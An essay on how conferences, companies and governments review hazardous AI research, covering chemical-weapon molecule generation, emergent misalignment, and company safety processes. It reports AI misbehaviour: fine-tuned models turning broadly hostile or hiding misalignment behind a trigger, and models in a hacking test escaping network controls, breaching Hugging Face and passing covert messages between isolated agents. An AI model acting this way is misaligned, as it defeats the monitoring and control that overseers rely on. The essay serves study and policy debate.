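The paper was already about the hazard when reviewers saw it. *Nature Machine Intelligence* thanks two of them by name: Gisbert Schneider, who works on computer-aided drug design, and Carina Prunkl, who led the 2021 analysis of the NeurIPS impact requirement. The paper therefore had reviewers with expertise in both chemistry and ethics, which few flagged conference papers get. Their reports don't seem to be public, so we can't tell what they asked for.

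Reviewers could have raised the hazard years earlier, when reviewing any paper on software that avoids toxic molecules. But a reviewer would have had to notice something the software's developers had missed.

Publishing the paper was defensible. As *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out, nobody synthesised the molecules, the team withheld operational details, and the work showed how easily someone could redirect such software, not that the particular structures were poisonous. Others in the field could have made the same change, and anyone wanting to use the result would still have had to make the chemical. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, calls the fear of AI-designed chemical weapons unreasonable, "as if we didn't already have enough of them". If that is right, the warning was less valuable but also less dangerous to publish.

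The warning reached both policymakers and researchers. The team briefed the White House science office, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, and NeurIPS put the paper on the reading list of its code of ethics. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* proposed adding noise to the sensitive parts of a dataset, so that models trained on it predict badly there. Urbina and colleagues conceded that their work also had a drawback, since they could erase the molecules but not the knowledge of how to generate them again.

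### Hacking agents without defences

Research on cyberattacks is a better test of whether authors do more than name a hazard, because NeurIPS expects papers on attacks to include a defence. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks by themselves. Of these, 31 (57%, which implies a sample of 54) acknowledged that others could misuse the work. Only 15% of all papers reported a concrete countermeasure, or 33% if general advice to defenders counts. While 44% stated both harms and benefits, only 7% documented how the authors weighed them and what they decided.

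These figures describe what authors published, not what reviewers asked of them. It may also be unreasonable to expect a specific countermeasure when an agent exploits known flaws, since the remedy is to install the updates. But every team has to decide whether to release its agent's code, and few explained their decision.

### Insecure code and a hostile model

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. The fine-tuned model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code. For example, it asserted that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

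The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the code alone didn't cause it. The team also trained a version that misbehaved only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. A developer who tested that model without the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

Researchers already knew that fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats emergent misalignment as a separate failure, because the bad behaviour spreads far beyond the subject of the training data. It also reports that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice tend to make harmful recommendations. Researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has such broad effects.

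ICML accepted the original paper in 2025, and *Nature* published a version of the work in 2026. There doesn't seem to be a public ethics review. The hazard was in the paper's title, so reviewers had little need to point it out, and ICML had no category for it.

A review before the experiment would probably have missed emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on bad code makes it misaligned more broadly. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the effect was discovered by accident and that experts surveyed before publication found it highly unexpected. A funding panel reading a plan to fine-tune a model on bad code might have worried only about the code.

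The two-sentence impact statement in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), a follow-up, begins with "an easy path for bad actors" to misalign a model, then mentions that others have found quick ways to realign one. But bad actors who can fine-tune a model can already train it to do exactly the harm they want, so making it broadly hostile adds little. The statement leaves out two cases that seem more worrying: a developer accidentally misaligning a model, and someone slipping bad examples into data that a developer will use.

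Both are reasons to publish, since developers can't guard against an effect they haven't heard of. Defences also came quickly. OpenAI researchers reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore a model's alignment. Follow-up work also made the effect easier to produce. Turner and colleagues produced it in a model with half a billion parameters, which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer. University researchers can therefore study it cheaply, but so can anyone else. The benefits of publishing still seem to outweigh the risks, mainly because small misaligned models can't do much damage. The case for publishing would be weaker for a method that reliably hid misalignment in the most capable models.

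### A paper that helps models improve models

Urbina's and Betley's teams both set out to warn people. Most papers that increase what AI can do have no such purpose, so reviewers have to find the hazard themselves. *DataEnvGym* (Khan, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025), which ICLR accepted, is a testbed for agents that improve other models. An agent examines a "student" model's mistakes, plans what the student should learn next and generates training data for it. The student trains on the data and is tested again, and the cycle repeats. The tasks are mathematics, programming and answering questions about images. The purpose is to automate work that people currently do to improve models.

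People who fear that AI development could move too fast for humans to oversee would see this as a small step in that direction. In the copy of the ICLR reviews hosted on Hugging Face, three of the four reviewers ticked "No ethics review needed". The fourth flagged the paper for bias and for "potentially harmful insights, methodologies and applications", but left the space for details empty. This reviewer also gave the paper an 8, the highest of the four scores, and listed the automation of data generation among its strengths.

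We can't know what the reviewer meant by the flag. It may have been about automated improvement or biased training data, or the reviewer may have ticked the wrong boxes. An ethics reviewer who received it would also have had to guess. None of the four reviews discusses the pace of AI development or human oversight of it. When ICLR's organisers sorted that year's ethics concerns, the largest group was about the legality of data, according to the forum post *ICLR 2025 Townhall* (root, 2025).

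Publishing DataEnvGym was also defensible. One reviewer noted that the experiments used fairly small models and datasets. Companies with far more computing power work on similar methods without submitting them to anyone, and a public testbed lets outsiders study how well such agents work. A critic could object that the planned public leaderboard encourages researchers to compete at automating AI development, but ICLR would have to reject a large part of its programme if it rejected papers for making models better.

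### Harmless papers, harmful direction

The same reasoning would justify accepting the next paper on automated improvement, and the one after that. Suppose that 1,000 papers over ten years contribute equally to making it possible to follow one person across every camera in a city. Removing any one paper would delay that capability by less than four days (3,650 days / 1,000). A reviewer who weighs this delay against a good piece of science will accept the paper, and so will the reviewers of the other 999. Each decision may be right, but together they allow the tracking capability to be developed.

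Surveillance technology has grown out of ordinary research. In *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* (*Nature*, 2025), Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues collected more than 19,000 papers from CVPR, the main computer vision conference, from 1990 to 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. They read 100 of the papers and 100 of the patents closely. Of these, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents involved extracting data about humans, and only 1% of each were solely about something else. The number of papers linked to patents that enable surveillance rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s.

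Kalluri and colleagues describe the targeting of humans as normal across the field. It is often hard to see in the text, because authors wrote about detecting or tracking "objects" and counted people among them. A reviewer who relied on that wording might see no connection to surveillance, and a keyword search would miss it too.

A patent can cite a paper without depending on it, and companies never use many of their patents. Data about humans are also used in medicine, road safety and film, so the 90% figure isn't a measure of surveillance. Part of the fivefold rise must reflect the growth of the conference. The results show that a technology with large effects on civil liberties can develop through papers that few people would have singled out. They can't show that ethics reviewers failed, because CVPR is not one of the three conferences compared here and the papers mostly predate ethics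 review at any of them.

Reviewers could in principle judge a paper by its research direction, but this would create three problems. They would have to treat the first paper on pedestrian tracking the same as the thousandth, although the first is a curiosity and an industry is building on the research by the time the thousandth appears. They would also need to agree on which directions are bad, but NeurIPS ethics reviewers in 2021 disagreed about a quarter of the papers they reviewed. And authors could reasonably object to being rejected because of what hundreds of other researchers had published.

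### Which risks should reviewers look for?

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell are among the best-known advocates of putting present harms first. In their 2023 response to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, they argued that talk of hypothetical future minds distracts from exploited workers, the taking of people's data, synthetic media and the concentration of power. They weren't writing about peer review, but their argument supports the way conferences review papers now, because reviewers who spend time on forecasts of catastrophe have less time for harms people already suffer.

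But researchers generated the toxic molecules by changing an existing program, so the danger did not depend on a hypothetical mind. Waiting for evidence of harm is also a poor policy when the first instance could kill thousands of people. The two camps are also less clearly divided than the debate suggests. Surveillance and military AI already harm identifiable people, yet reviewers who look mainly at consent and bias can easily miss when a paper contributes to them.

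Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika thought that AI research lacked any systematic discussion of its worst possible outcomes. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), they proposed a sheet for authors to fill in about existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. In the first part, authors explain how their work might make advanced AI systems safer and whether the result depends on fragile assumptions. In the second part, which covers the balance between safety and general capabilities, they name a way in which their paper could speed up general capabilities or make existential threats arrive sooner.

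To answer the complaint that such risks are too speculative to review, Hendrycks and Mazeika borrowed from hazard analysis in engineering, where people plan for rare failures without knowing their exact probability. The reviewers of DataEnvGym would also have known what there was to discuss if they had seen an honest answer to the question about capabilities.

Few people outside its authors' circle used the sheet. Hendrycks helped organise a safety workshop at NeurIPS in 2022 that offered $50,000 in prizes for papers that analysed their relation to AI risk. He and collaborators attached completed sheets to later papers, including *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), on reading and steering a model's internal states, and *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), on measuring and removing a model's knowledge of weapons. None of the three conferences includes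 the sheet in its 2026 criteria.

Sceptics reasonably reply that experience with broader-impact statements suggests how researchers would fill in a compulsory sheet. Most would write a few sentences about familiar dangers, and those submitting safety papers would use the first part to advertise their work. Even if an answer were candid, the reviewer would not know what to do with it. If DataEnvGym had conceded that it speeds up general capabilities, ICLR would still have had no rule for how to respond. The sheet is more useful to a team choosing its next project, because the answers can still affect the choice.

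Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that people mostly can't judge whether a model is safe by examining the model alone, because the harm depends on how and where someone uses it. For example, a phishing email can be word for word the same as an honest marketing email. It is malicious because of the page it links to, which the model that wrote the text has no access to. They conclude that defences belong mainly where attacks arrive, such as in email filters.

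They were writing about models, but a conference reviewer knows even less about how the work will be used than someone testing a finished model does. On this view, reviewing individual papers addresses neither camp's concerns, because it can neither establish whether a face generator will harm anyone in particular nor stop a direction of research that many papers share.

This goes too far for papers that carry much of the hazard themselves. A working exploit for unpatched software is dangerous wherever it ends up, and a reviewer can insist that the authors warn the software's owner first. Datasets are another exception, because hundreds of later papers may depend on one. DukeMTMC, a video dataset of pedestrians on a university campus, was standard in research on recognising people across cameras until its creators took it down. NeurIPS now says submissions should not use a version of it.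 A reviewer who had questioned the original dataset might have affected many papers at once.

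## How much consequential research never reaches an outside ethics review?

Researchers at AI companies often don't have to submit their work for outside ethics review. A company that pays for its own research doesn't need a grant, the US rules on human subjects mostly don't apply to it, and it can announce its results on its own website.

Nobody seems to have counted how much research avoids all three checks, and outsiders couldn't count all of it because some is secret. The nearest available figure is the share of notable models built by companies, which Stanford's annual AI Index put at nearly 90% in 2024, up from about 60% in 2023. This doesn't measure how much consequential research escapes review, because companies also submit papers about their models, and a small university model of toxic chemicals may be more hazardous than a large chatbot. But most of the people who train the most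 capable systems work where no outside funder or board has to approve the training.

### Four ways round

The simplest way to avoid outside ethics review is to publish first. OpenAI posted its GPT-3 paper as a preprint in May 2020 and offered the model to developers in June, months before NeurIPS decided whether to accept the paper. The paper had the longest impact statement of that year, but no ethics reviewer could have affected the launch. Luccioni and colleagues also reported a concern that a paper's visibility could sway reviewers, since NeurIPS had no explicit policy on press releases or social media before or during the review period.

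A company can also publish research without submitting it to a conference. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* presented two attacks its researchers had found with an AI model. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use.

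Outsiders could examine these results once they were public. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that the HAWK attack is easy to verify because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. The AES result is harder to verify because even when a computer checks a formal proof, a human expert often still has to confirm that the theorem states the right thing. Such checks test whether the attacks work, but they happen after release, so they could not inform Anthropic's decision to publish the results.

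Self-funding is the third way research avoids outside review. Bernstein and colleagues point out that IRBs arose from a condition on public funds, and the review that they run at Stanford depends on withholding a grant. When a company funds research from its own revenue, only the company can withhold the money.

Some research is never published. This reduces the risk of misuse, since a criminal can't copy a secret method. It does little to reduce the risk from misalignment, because a misaligned system can do damage inside the company that built it.

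### What companies use instead

Microsoft Research has had an ethics review programme since 2013, seven years before the NeurIPS pilot. Bernstein and colleagues describe its approach as anthropological, meaning that reviewers consider effects on communities and societies as well as on individuals. Far more projects need review under that approach than under the Common Rule. Microsoft runs the programme itself, and there doesn't seem to be a public record of which projects it has changed or stopped.

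In 2022, DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, described how it reviews its research when it explained its release of AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A multidisciplinary internal committee met every two weeks to evaluate projects, papers and collaborations. For AlphaFold, the company also consulted more than 30 outside experts in fields such as biosecurity and human rights. The company chose to bring them this case, and they gave advice, but the company made the decision itself. The committee's decisions on other projects don't seem to be public.

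Both programmes resemble ethics review because they look at research projects. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a different kind of review. A Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), goes through the document stage by stage. A model moves from research to use by staff and then to release, and before each move both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review.

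| Stage | What the model can reach | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment, with no internet during training | Isolation and monitoring |
| Use by staff | The internet, the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure | The model's alignment, filters against misuse, monitoring |
| Release | Whatever customers connect it to | The same filters and alignment, plus investigations after the fact |

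Before staff can use a model in their ordinary work, OpenAI tests whether it tries to bypass security restrictions and whether monitors can follow what it is doing. The company also replays records of past programming work to see how the model would have behaved. If the evidence is inadequate, OpenAI says it may stop training or withhold a release.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* (2025) leaves decisions about safeguards to people who work for the company or sit on its board. An internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, top management can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees these decisions. A model that reaches the framework's "High" capability threshold can't be deployed until OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the risks. One that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

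The public learns most about the models OpenAI releases. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to publish its findings with each new frontier model (one of its most capable). Incidents during research can also become public, since any employee can propose one for disclosure. If colleagues disagree, the same internal group decides. OpenAI's framework for complying with the EU AI Act and a Californian law on frontier models leaves a similar gap. It covers models used only inside the company in some cases, and only for risks that arise when a model gets round human oversight.

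Outsiders have some access. OpenAI has third parties test its most capable models before release, and in November 2026 it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring on its premises. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Even with full access, an assessor who finds a problem would depend on management to act on it.

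OpenAI itself treats the system as unfinished. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that aviation and nuclear power rely on, though OpenAI called that an aspiration.

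### Judging models instead of papers

A model review covers what the finished system can do and whether its safeguards hold. If a company built the imagined face generator, tests like OpenAI's would show whether the model evades its restrictions or helps with cyberattacks, but not whether the people in the portraits had consented or whether the raters earned a fair wage. Somebody else in the company, perhaps a lawyer, would have to raise those conduct risks.

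Model reviews can catch a dangerous capability that builds up across many papers, even when each paper adds so little that a conference reviewer can reasonably accept it. Testers measure what the model can do, whatever mix of methods produced it, and compare the result with a capability threshold. They also look for misalignment, which has no category of its own on the conference forms. But the capability already exists by the time they measure it, and a published method may have spread to developers who run no such tests.

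Measuring a model's abilities can also be hazardous. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to 日本時事新聞, the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release. It had written files to an internal service for software components, and agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another then used that service to leave each other messages.

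The test had no human subjects, so an American IRB would have had no reason to review it even if a university had run it. METR and another outside research organisation, Redwood Research, published their own investigations afterwards. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and tightened its requirements.

On 20 September, soon after the new controls were introduced, an agent in training exploited a badly configured part of the network to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, and later built a system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. University and conference ethics committees can't watch an experiment this closely, but most of what outsiders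 know about the response comes from OpenAI, which ran the experiment.

### Weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption

Late in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide what to do with research results that could hurt almost everyone who uses the internet. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects online traffic. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, have always existed, and pose no immediate threat to the public. The findings don't affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers and rests on different mathematics.

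The companies told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also tightened security around their strongest models and are adding safeguards to stop commercial and internal models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The usual advice to a researcher who finds a security flaw is to warn the owner and wait for a repair before publishing. In this case the flaw is in mathematics, so there is no owner to warn, and the repair requires a great many organisations to replace their encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027.

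The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government and also helps protect its systems, wanted more than careful disclosure. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Google had also told the government of unexpectedly fast progress, and that the government asked the companies to pause this work. VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them did. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post, cites two unnamed sources who say that all three paused. They said Google's cryptography research effectively stopped in November, and one said Anthropic's pause began in October. The two companies' joint statement doesn't mention a pause.

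On 2 December, three federal bodies including the NSA said that they saw no immediate and widespread threat from the encryption flaws. But on the same day, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), a notice signed only by the NSA called the flaws a significant threat to systems that keep sensitive information secret. Both statements could be true if the threat is serious but some way off. Outside cryptographers can't check whether that is the case, because nobody has published which algorithms are affected.

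Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, objected to part of this approach in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She supports closer coordination between the companies, the security agencies and academic cryptographers, and considers responsible disclosure essential when people need time to repair deployed systems, but she objects to slowing the research itself. She argues that cryptography is strong because researchers have spent decades openly trying to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She discloses in the article that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

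In her dissent, she objected to slowing research, and the companies quoted her to support their own position. They agreed that slowing legitimate research won't keep adversaries from making the same discoveries. If Reuters's sources are right, the companies had already slowed their own research by the time they published that argument.

If Goldwasser is right about rivals, and other researchers are likely to find the same weaknesses, withholding the methods can at best give organisations more time to replace their encryption. Replacing it takes months or years, so the extra time is valuable, but only if organisations use it. Google and Mozilla, which make web browsers, sped up their move to stronger encryption after the December announcement. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, also fell sharply, so even a warning with no technical details caused losses.

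The NSA is considering going further. According to the same Reuters story, its proposals include requiring security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptographic work and letting the agency see any significant findings first. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Governments have rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science, and an American attempt to control encryption software failed in the 1990s. Altman said the government should decide "who sees what when".

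So an outside body did review this research, and it had more influence than any ethics reviewer has. A conference could have refused to publish a paper on the weaknesses, but it couldn't have kept the authors from posting it or asked them to stop working. VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, which he likens to "a secret regulatory regime". But the NSA breaks codes and could use an undisclosed weakness itself, so it isn't a neutral judge of who should learn about one. Its reasons are also secret, so other researchers can't learn from them how to handle their next discovery.

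### Do conference norms reach the companies?

Defenders of conference review can reply that it still shapes company research indirectly. Many company researchers trained at universities and have had papers reviewed at NeurIPS or ICML. They may keep the habit of asking about harms when they do work they never submit to a conference, and companies may copy conferences' review procedures.

There is little evidence that conference ethics reviews led companies and universities to set up their own. The most direct claim comes from Luccioni and colleagues, who say the NeurIPS process helped prompt the reviews at Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford. They were among the organisers of that process and gave no details. Microsoft Research's programme is older than the NeurIPS process, although the claim may refer to a later effort at Microsoft. Stanford's is the only case in which the people involved explain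 the influence in any detail. Its founders credited Microsoft's programme with inspiring their review's broad view of harm, and saw conference requirements as worthwhile but enforced only at the end of research.

The long GPT-3 statement is also weak evidence, because its authors included specialists in such harms who might have written much the same statement without being asked.

The cryptography case is better evidence that a research community's norms can govern unpublished work. Anthropic and OpenAI reported the weaknesses before publishing anything about them, and justified the search with an old principle of the field, that systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". Cryptographers and security researchers have had decades to develop these norms for handling flaws. Machine learning conferences have reviewed ethics since 2020, but they have no comparably settled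 rule for a method that makes models more dangerous. The companies also had a powerful agency watching and customers to lose, so it is hard to say how much the norms contributed.

No study seems to have followed researchers from conference review into company work. The effect of review on that work would be hard to measure because internal decisions leave few public traces, and people who choose safety work at a company probably cared about harm before any reviewer asked them to. The evidence from published work isn't encouraging, since most researchers whose ICLR papers were flagged and rejected didn't change their research, even though anyone could compare the next version.

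## Which changes would make review catch more, and at what cost?

New conference rules wouldn't apply to work that companies never submit. For submitted papers, reformers have proposed ways to find more problems, raise them earlier and keep authors from ignoring them. Most of these proposals are supported by arguments rather than trials.

### Carrying a flag to the next conference

After a rejection, authors can send an unchanged paper to new reviewers, who will probably miss the ethics problem that earlier reviewers flagged. Nishi and colleagues would therefore require authors to tell the next conference, in confidence, what type of ethics concern was raised and whether they changed the research or disputed the concern. An independent ethics reviewer could then examine the paper. The technical reviewers would not see the earlier reviews or scores, and the first conference's verdict would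 not bind the second.

The case for this rule rests on the finding that most researchers whose ICLR papers were flagged and rejected left the research unchanged. The rule's main weakness is that it relies on authors to report themselves. A conference could check their answers against ICLR's public reviews, but NeurIPS and ICML publish a rejected paper's reviews only if the authors agree, so their chairs would have to share the other records privately. Computer security offers a precedent. USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) lets the chairs of USENIX Security show confidential submissions to other conferences' chairs to catch papers submitted to two places at once.

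Mistaken flags would also carry over when a paper is resubmitted, and its authors would have to defend themselves again. The extra reviewing would be modest, though. ICLR's reviewers flagged 1,100 papers in 2026. If three quarters of those were rejected or withdrawn, as in the years Nishi and colleagues studied, about 800 flags would carry over to submissions elsewhere, and several conferences would share the work of reviewing them.

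### Reviewing the plan before the paper

Nishi and colleagues also suggest that conferences require an ethics pre-submission. Before they could submit a full paper, authors would have to submit their plans for collecting data and running experiments, early enough to change them.

Stanford's review offers some evidence that early questions can change a project's design, but its panel handles only a few dozen AI proposals a year, and a large conference receives 20,000 papers or more. Many machine learning projects also change direction within months, and some authors would write their project plan only after they had the results. Even an honest plan wouldn't include a discovery nobody expects, such as emergent misalignment.

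A voluntary advice service would cost less. Three junior security researchers told Hantke and colleagues that they would like to consult an ethics committee about their ideas, but at least four senior researchers thought committees didn't have the capacity. Two senior researchers recalled a service like this that had closed, partly because few people used it. They suspected that the teams most in need of advice don't think about ethics beforehand.

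A voluntary service misses careless teams, but making it compulsory means processing every team's plans. One compromise would be to require a short form from everyone and discuss only the riskiest plans. The form could borrow questions from Hendrycks and Mazeika's existential-risk sheet, since teams could still change their plans in response to their answers.

### Software that reads every paper

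Conference organisers already search submissions for words such as "surveillance". A language model could read each paper in full and might recognise a tracking method even if the paper never uses the word. NeurIPS tried something related in 2024, but to help authors fill in their checklists rather than to detect violations.

Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024), in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, describe how the assistant worked. Before the submission deadline, volunteer authors uploaded their paper with its completed checklist. For each of the 15 questions, the program gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the question, the conference's guidelines, the authors' answer and justification, and the text of the paper. The model returned comments and a score of 0 for critical issues, 0.5 for minor improvements or 1 for no issues. The team feared that the model would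 be too harsh, so authors saw "needs improvement" for both 0 and 0.5. Reviewers never saw the results.

The assistant received 234 submissions of 184 different papers, and 63 authors answered a survey both before and after using it. Afterwards, 70% planned to make changes and 70% called it useful, about 20 percentage points fewer than had expected to find it useful. Of the 52 responses that described problems, 20 said the feedback was inaccurate and 14 said it was too strict. The model treated a thought experiment in one paper as a real experiment, and it inferred from a discussion of "interpretability" in another that the research involved human subjects.

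Most of the changes were to the checklist. Of the 35 responses that described planned revisions, 14 mentioned fuller justifications for checklist answers and 6 mentioned more detail on experiments, datasets or computing. None of the themes the team lists involves a change in how a project handled a risk. Forty papers went through the assistant twice, and authors at least doubled the length of more than half of the justifications they revised. Three authors changed their answer on societal impacts from "NA" to "Yes".

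This version would have made a poor screening tool. It told every author to improve between 8 and 13 of the 15 answers, so organisers couldn't have used it to pick out the worrying papers. The question about the code of ethics was the only one where its scores for a single paper varied about as much from run to run as its scores for different papers did. Goldberg and colleagues also found that fabricated justifications, rewritten with the help of AI, earned better scores. Authors would gain a lot from fabricating justifications if organisers used the scores to screen papers, though they gain nothing when the tool only advises them privately.

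The models of late 2026 are much better than GPT-4 and would probably make fewer factual mistakes, but better models would not remove the incentive to game the system. They also wouldn't settle what counts as an ethical issue, which human ethics reviewers often disagree about. Screening is easier when there is a fact to check. For example, USENIX Security will run an open-source tool on its 2027 submissions to find invented references.

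Organisers also need to know what the software misses. Hantke and colleagues recommend that ethics committees check random samples if they can't read everything. Suppose that 8% of 20,000 papers have an ethical issue, which is the lower of the two estimates from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. A random sample of 500 papers would contain about 40 of the 1,600 with an issue. Checking the sample would catch few of the problem papers, but it is a good way to measure how many the reviewers and the software overlook.

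### Better-informed reviewers

Review sometimes fails because reviewers lack the right expertise. One author interviewed by Nishi and colleagues complained that computer science reviewers had focused on one aspect of the project and missed the larger picture. Nishi and colleagues think authors would take criticism more seriously from reviewers who know the authors' field.

Hantke and colleagues asked 20 security researchers to rate proposals, including several improvements of this kind, from 1 to 5.

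| Proposal | Average rating | An objection |
|---|---|---|
| Outside ethics experts on committees | 4.60 | They may not understand the technology |
| Teaching material for each research method | 4.60 | Many authors would only skim it |
| Mentors for new committee members | 4.25 | Good mentoring takes time |
| Ethics training for reviewers | 4.10 | Those who don't care would skip it |
| One committee for the four main security conferences | 4.00 | The conferences have different managers and tight schedules |
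| Written summaries of ethics discussions | 3.90 | They could reveal sensitive details |
| A badge for thorough ethical reflection | 2.45 | Ethics is too subjective to certify |

The ratings probably overstate the support, because the interviewers told people to ignore feasibility. They also measure how popular the changes are rather than how well they work. In 2025, USENIX Security tried one of the changes tied for the top rating by pairing philosophers with technical members of its ethics committee, and two interviewees said that this worked well.

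The easiest improvement may be to require a written reason for every flag. The security researchers rated free-text explanations for the committee 4.55 and numerical ethics scores 2.55. But the form would have to reject answers with no content, since ACL's reviewers often entered "None" in a field meant for such reasons.

### Impact statements with references

Conferences are partly responsible for vague impact statements. ICML has offered authors a ready-made statement that their work has many potential consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who worked on two studies of NeurIPS impact statements, proposed in *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024) that authors instead discuss harms in their related work section and cite existing criticism of similar technology.

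She gives four reasons. Critics have less incentive than authors to play down a harm. Authors know what to expect if they leave out relevant earlier work, but they can't tell how reviewers use an impact statement. Machine learning researchers have little training in social questions and would do better to start with people who study them. And authors often write the related work section early, when they might still change course.

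In the comments below the post, one reader objected to her proposal, predicting that authors would copy the same citations from paper to paper and that critics would rush to write the standard critique of each popular method. The reader also pointed out that a new line of research may have no critics yet, which is a serious problem when the research is hazardous. Before Urbina and colleagues' experiment, a search for critics of drug-discovery software might have turned up nothing useful. The proposal would probably improve what authors write about bias and privacy, which many scholars have studied, more than what they write about unfamiliar dangers.

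The same reader asked for evidence that impact statements do anything, and suggested exempting a random half of NeurIPS papers and comparing the two groups' effects a year later. A year is a short time for effects to appear, and few papers have effects anyone could trace. Hullman's own hypothesis is easier to test. A conference could randomly assign authors to write a separate statement or to discuss harms with references, then have experts grade the results without knowing which instructions the authors received.

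### Going back to finished research

Ethics committees in health research approve a study on the basis of predicted harms and benefits, but rarely learn which of them occurred. *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* (Dawson, Lignou and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposes reviewing the ethics of a project again once it is over. This could be done through a meeting of the research team, a discussion in the ethics committee, a focus group with the community or a survey of participants. Risky, new or complex projects would get more attention than routine ones.

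Dawson and colleagues compare this to clinical audit, in which doctors review past cases to improve later treatment. They concede that it could become another formality and that it can't be assumed to work, so they want researchers to study its effects from the start. They write mainly about research in wars and disasters, where plans often change.

Machine learning conferences could apply the idea to downstream risk by checking, three years after flagging a set of papers, who had used the models or datasets and whether the feared misuse had happened. They could also check a random set of unflagged papers. This wouldn't undo any harm, and quiet misuse would be hard to find. But reviewers would learn which of their warnings had been right, and they get almost no such feedback now.

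Researchers who admit to harm would need some protection. Under USENIX's 2026 guidelines, authors who discover afterwards that their research hurt someone should document the harm and what they did about it, but their paper may still be rejected. The guidelines also prohibit a team from causing a harm it foresaw and then advising others on how to avoid it.

### Security conferences after the Linux case

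Computer security has gone further than machine learning in making authors explain the ethics of their research. The best-known trigger was a paper by Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota on how to slip vulnerabilities into open-source software. The researchers had sent deliberately flawed changes to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, without their consent.

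The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, another leading conference, accepted the paper for 2021. A group of security professionals and academics learned of this on Twitter and objected in a letter to the chairs, *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, that the researchers had experimented on human subjects, the developers. The researchers withdrew the paper. In May 2021, the program committee of IEEE S&P (2021) published a statement on the case and outlined changes to its process, and the chairs announced that the conference would have an ethical review board from 2022.

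USENIX Security also set up an ethics committee in 2022, and it made an ethics section compulsory for 2025. That year, the conference rejected 350 of its 2,385 submissions for breaking its submission rules. It rejected 245 of these in the first of two rounds, more than 20% of that round's submissions, mainly because of missing ethics sections. The second round therefore had at least 1,160 submissions, and its 105 rejections were at most about 9% of them. Authors evidently learned to include the section, but these figures don't measure whether their research became safer.

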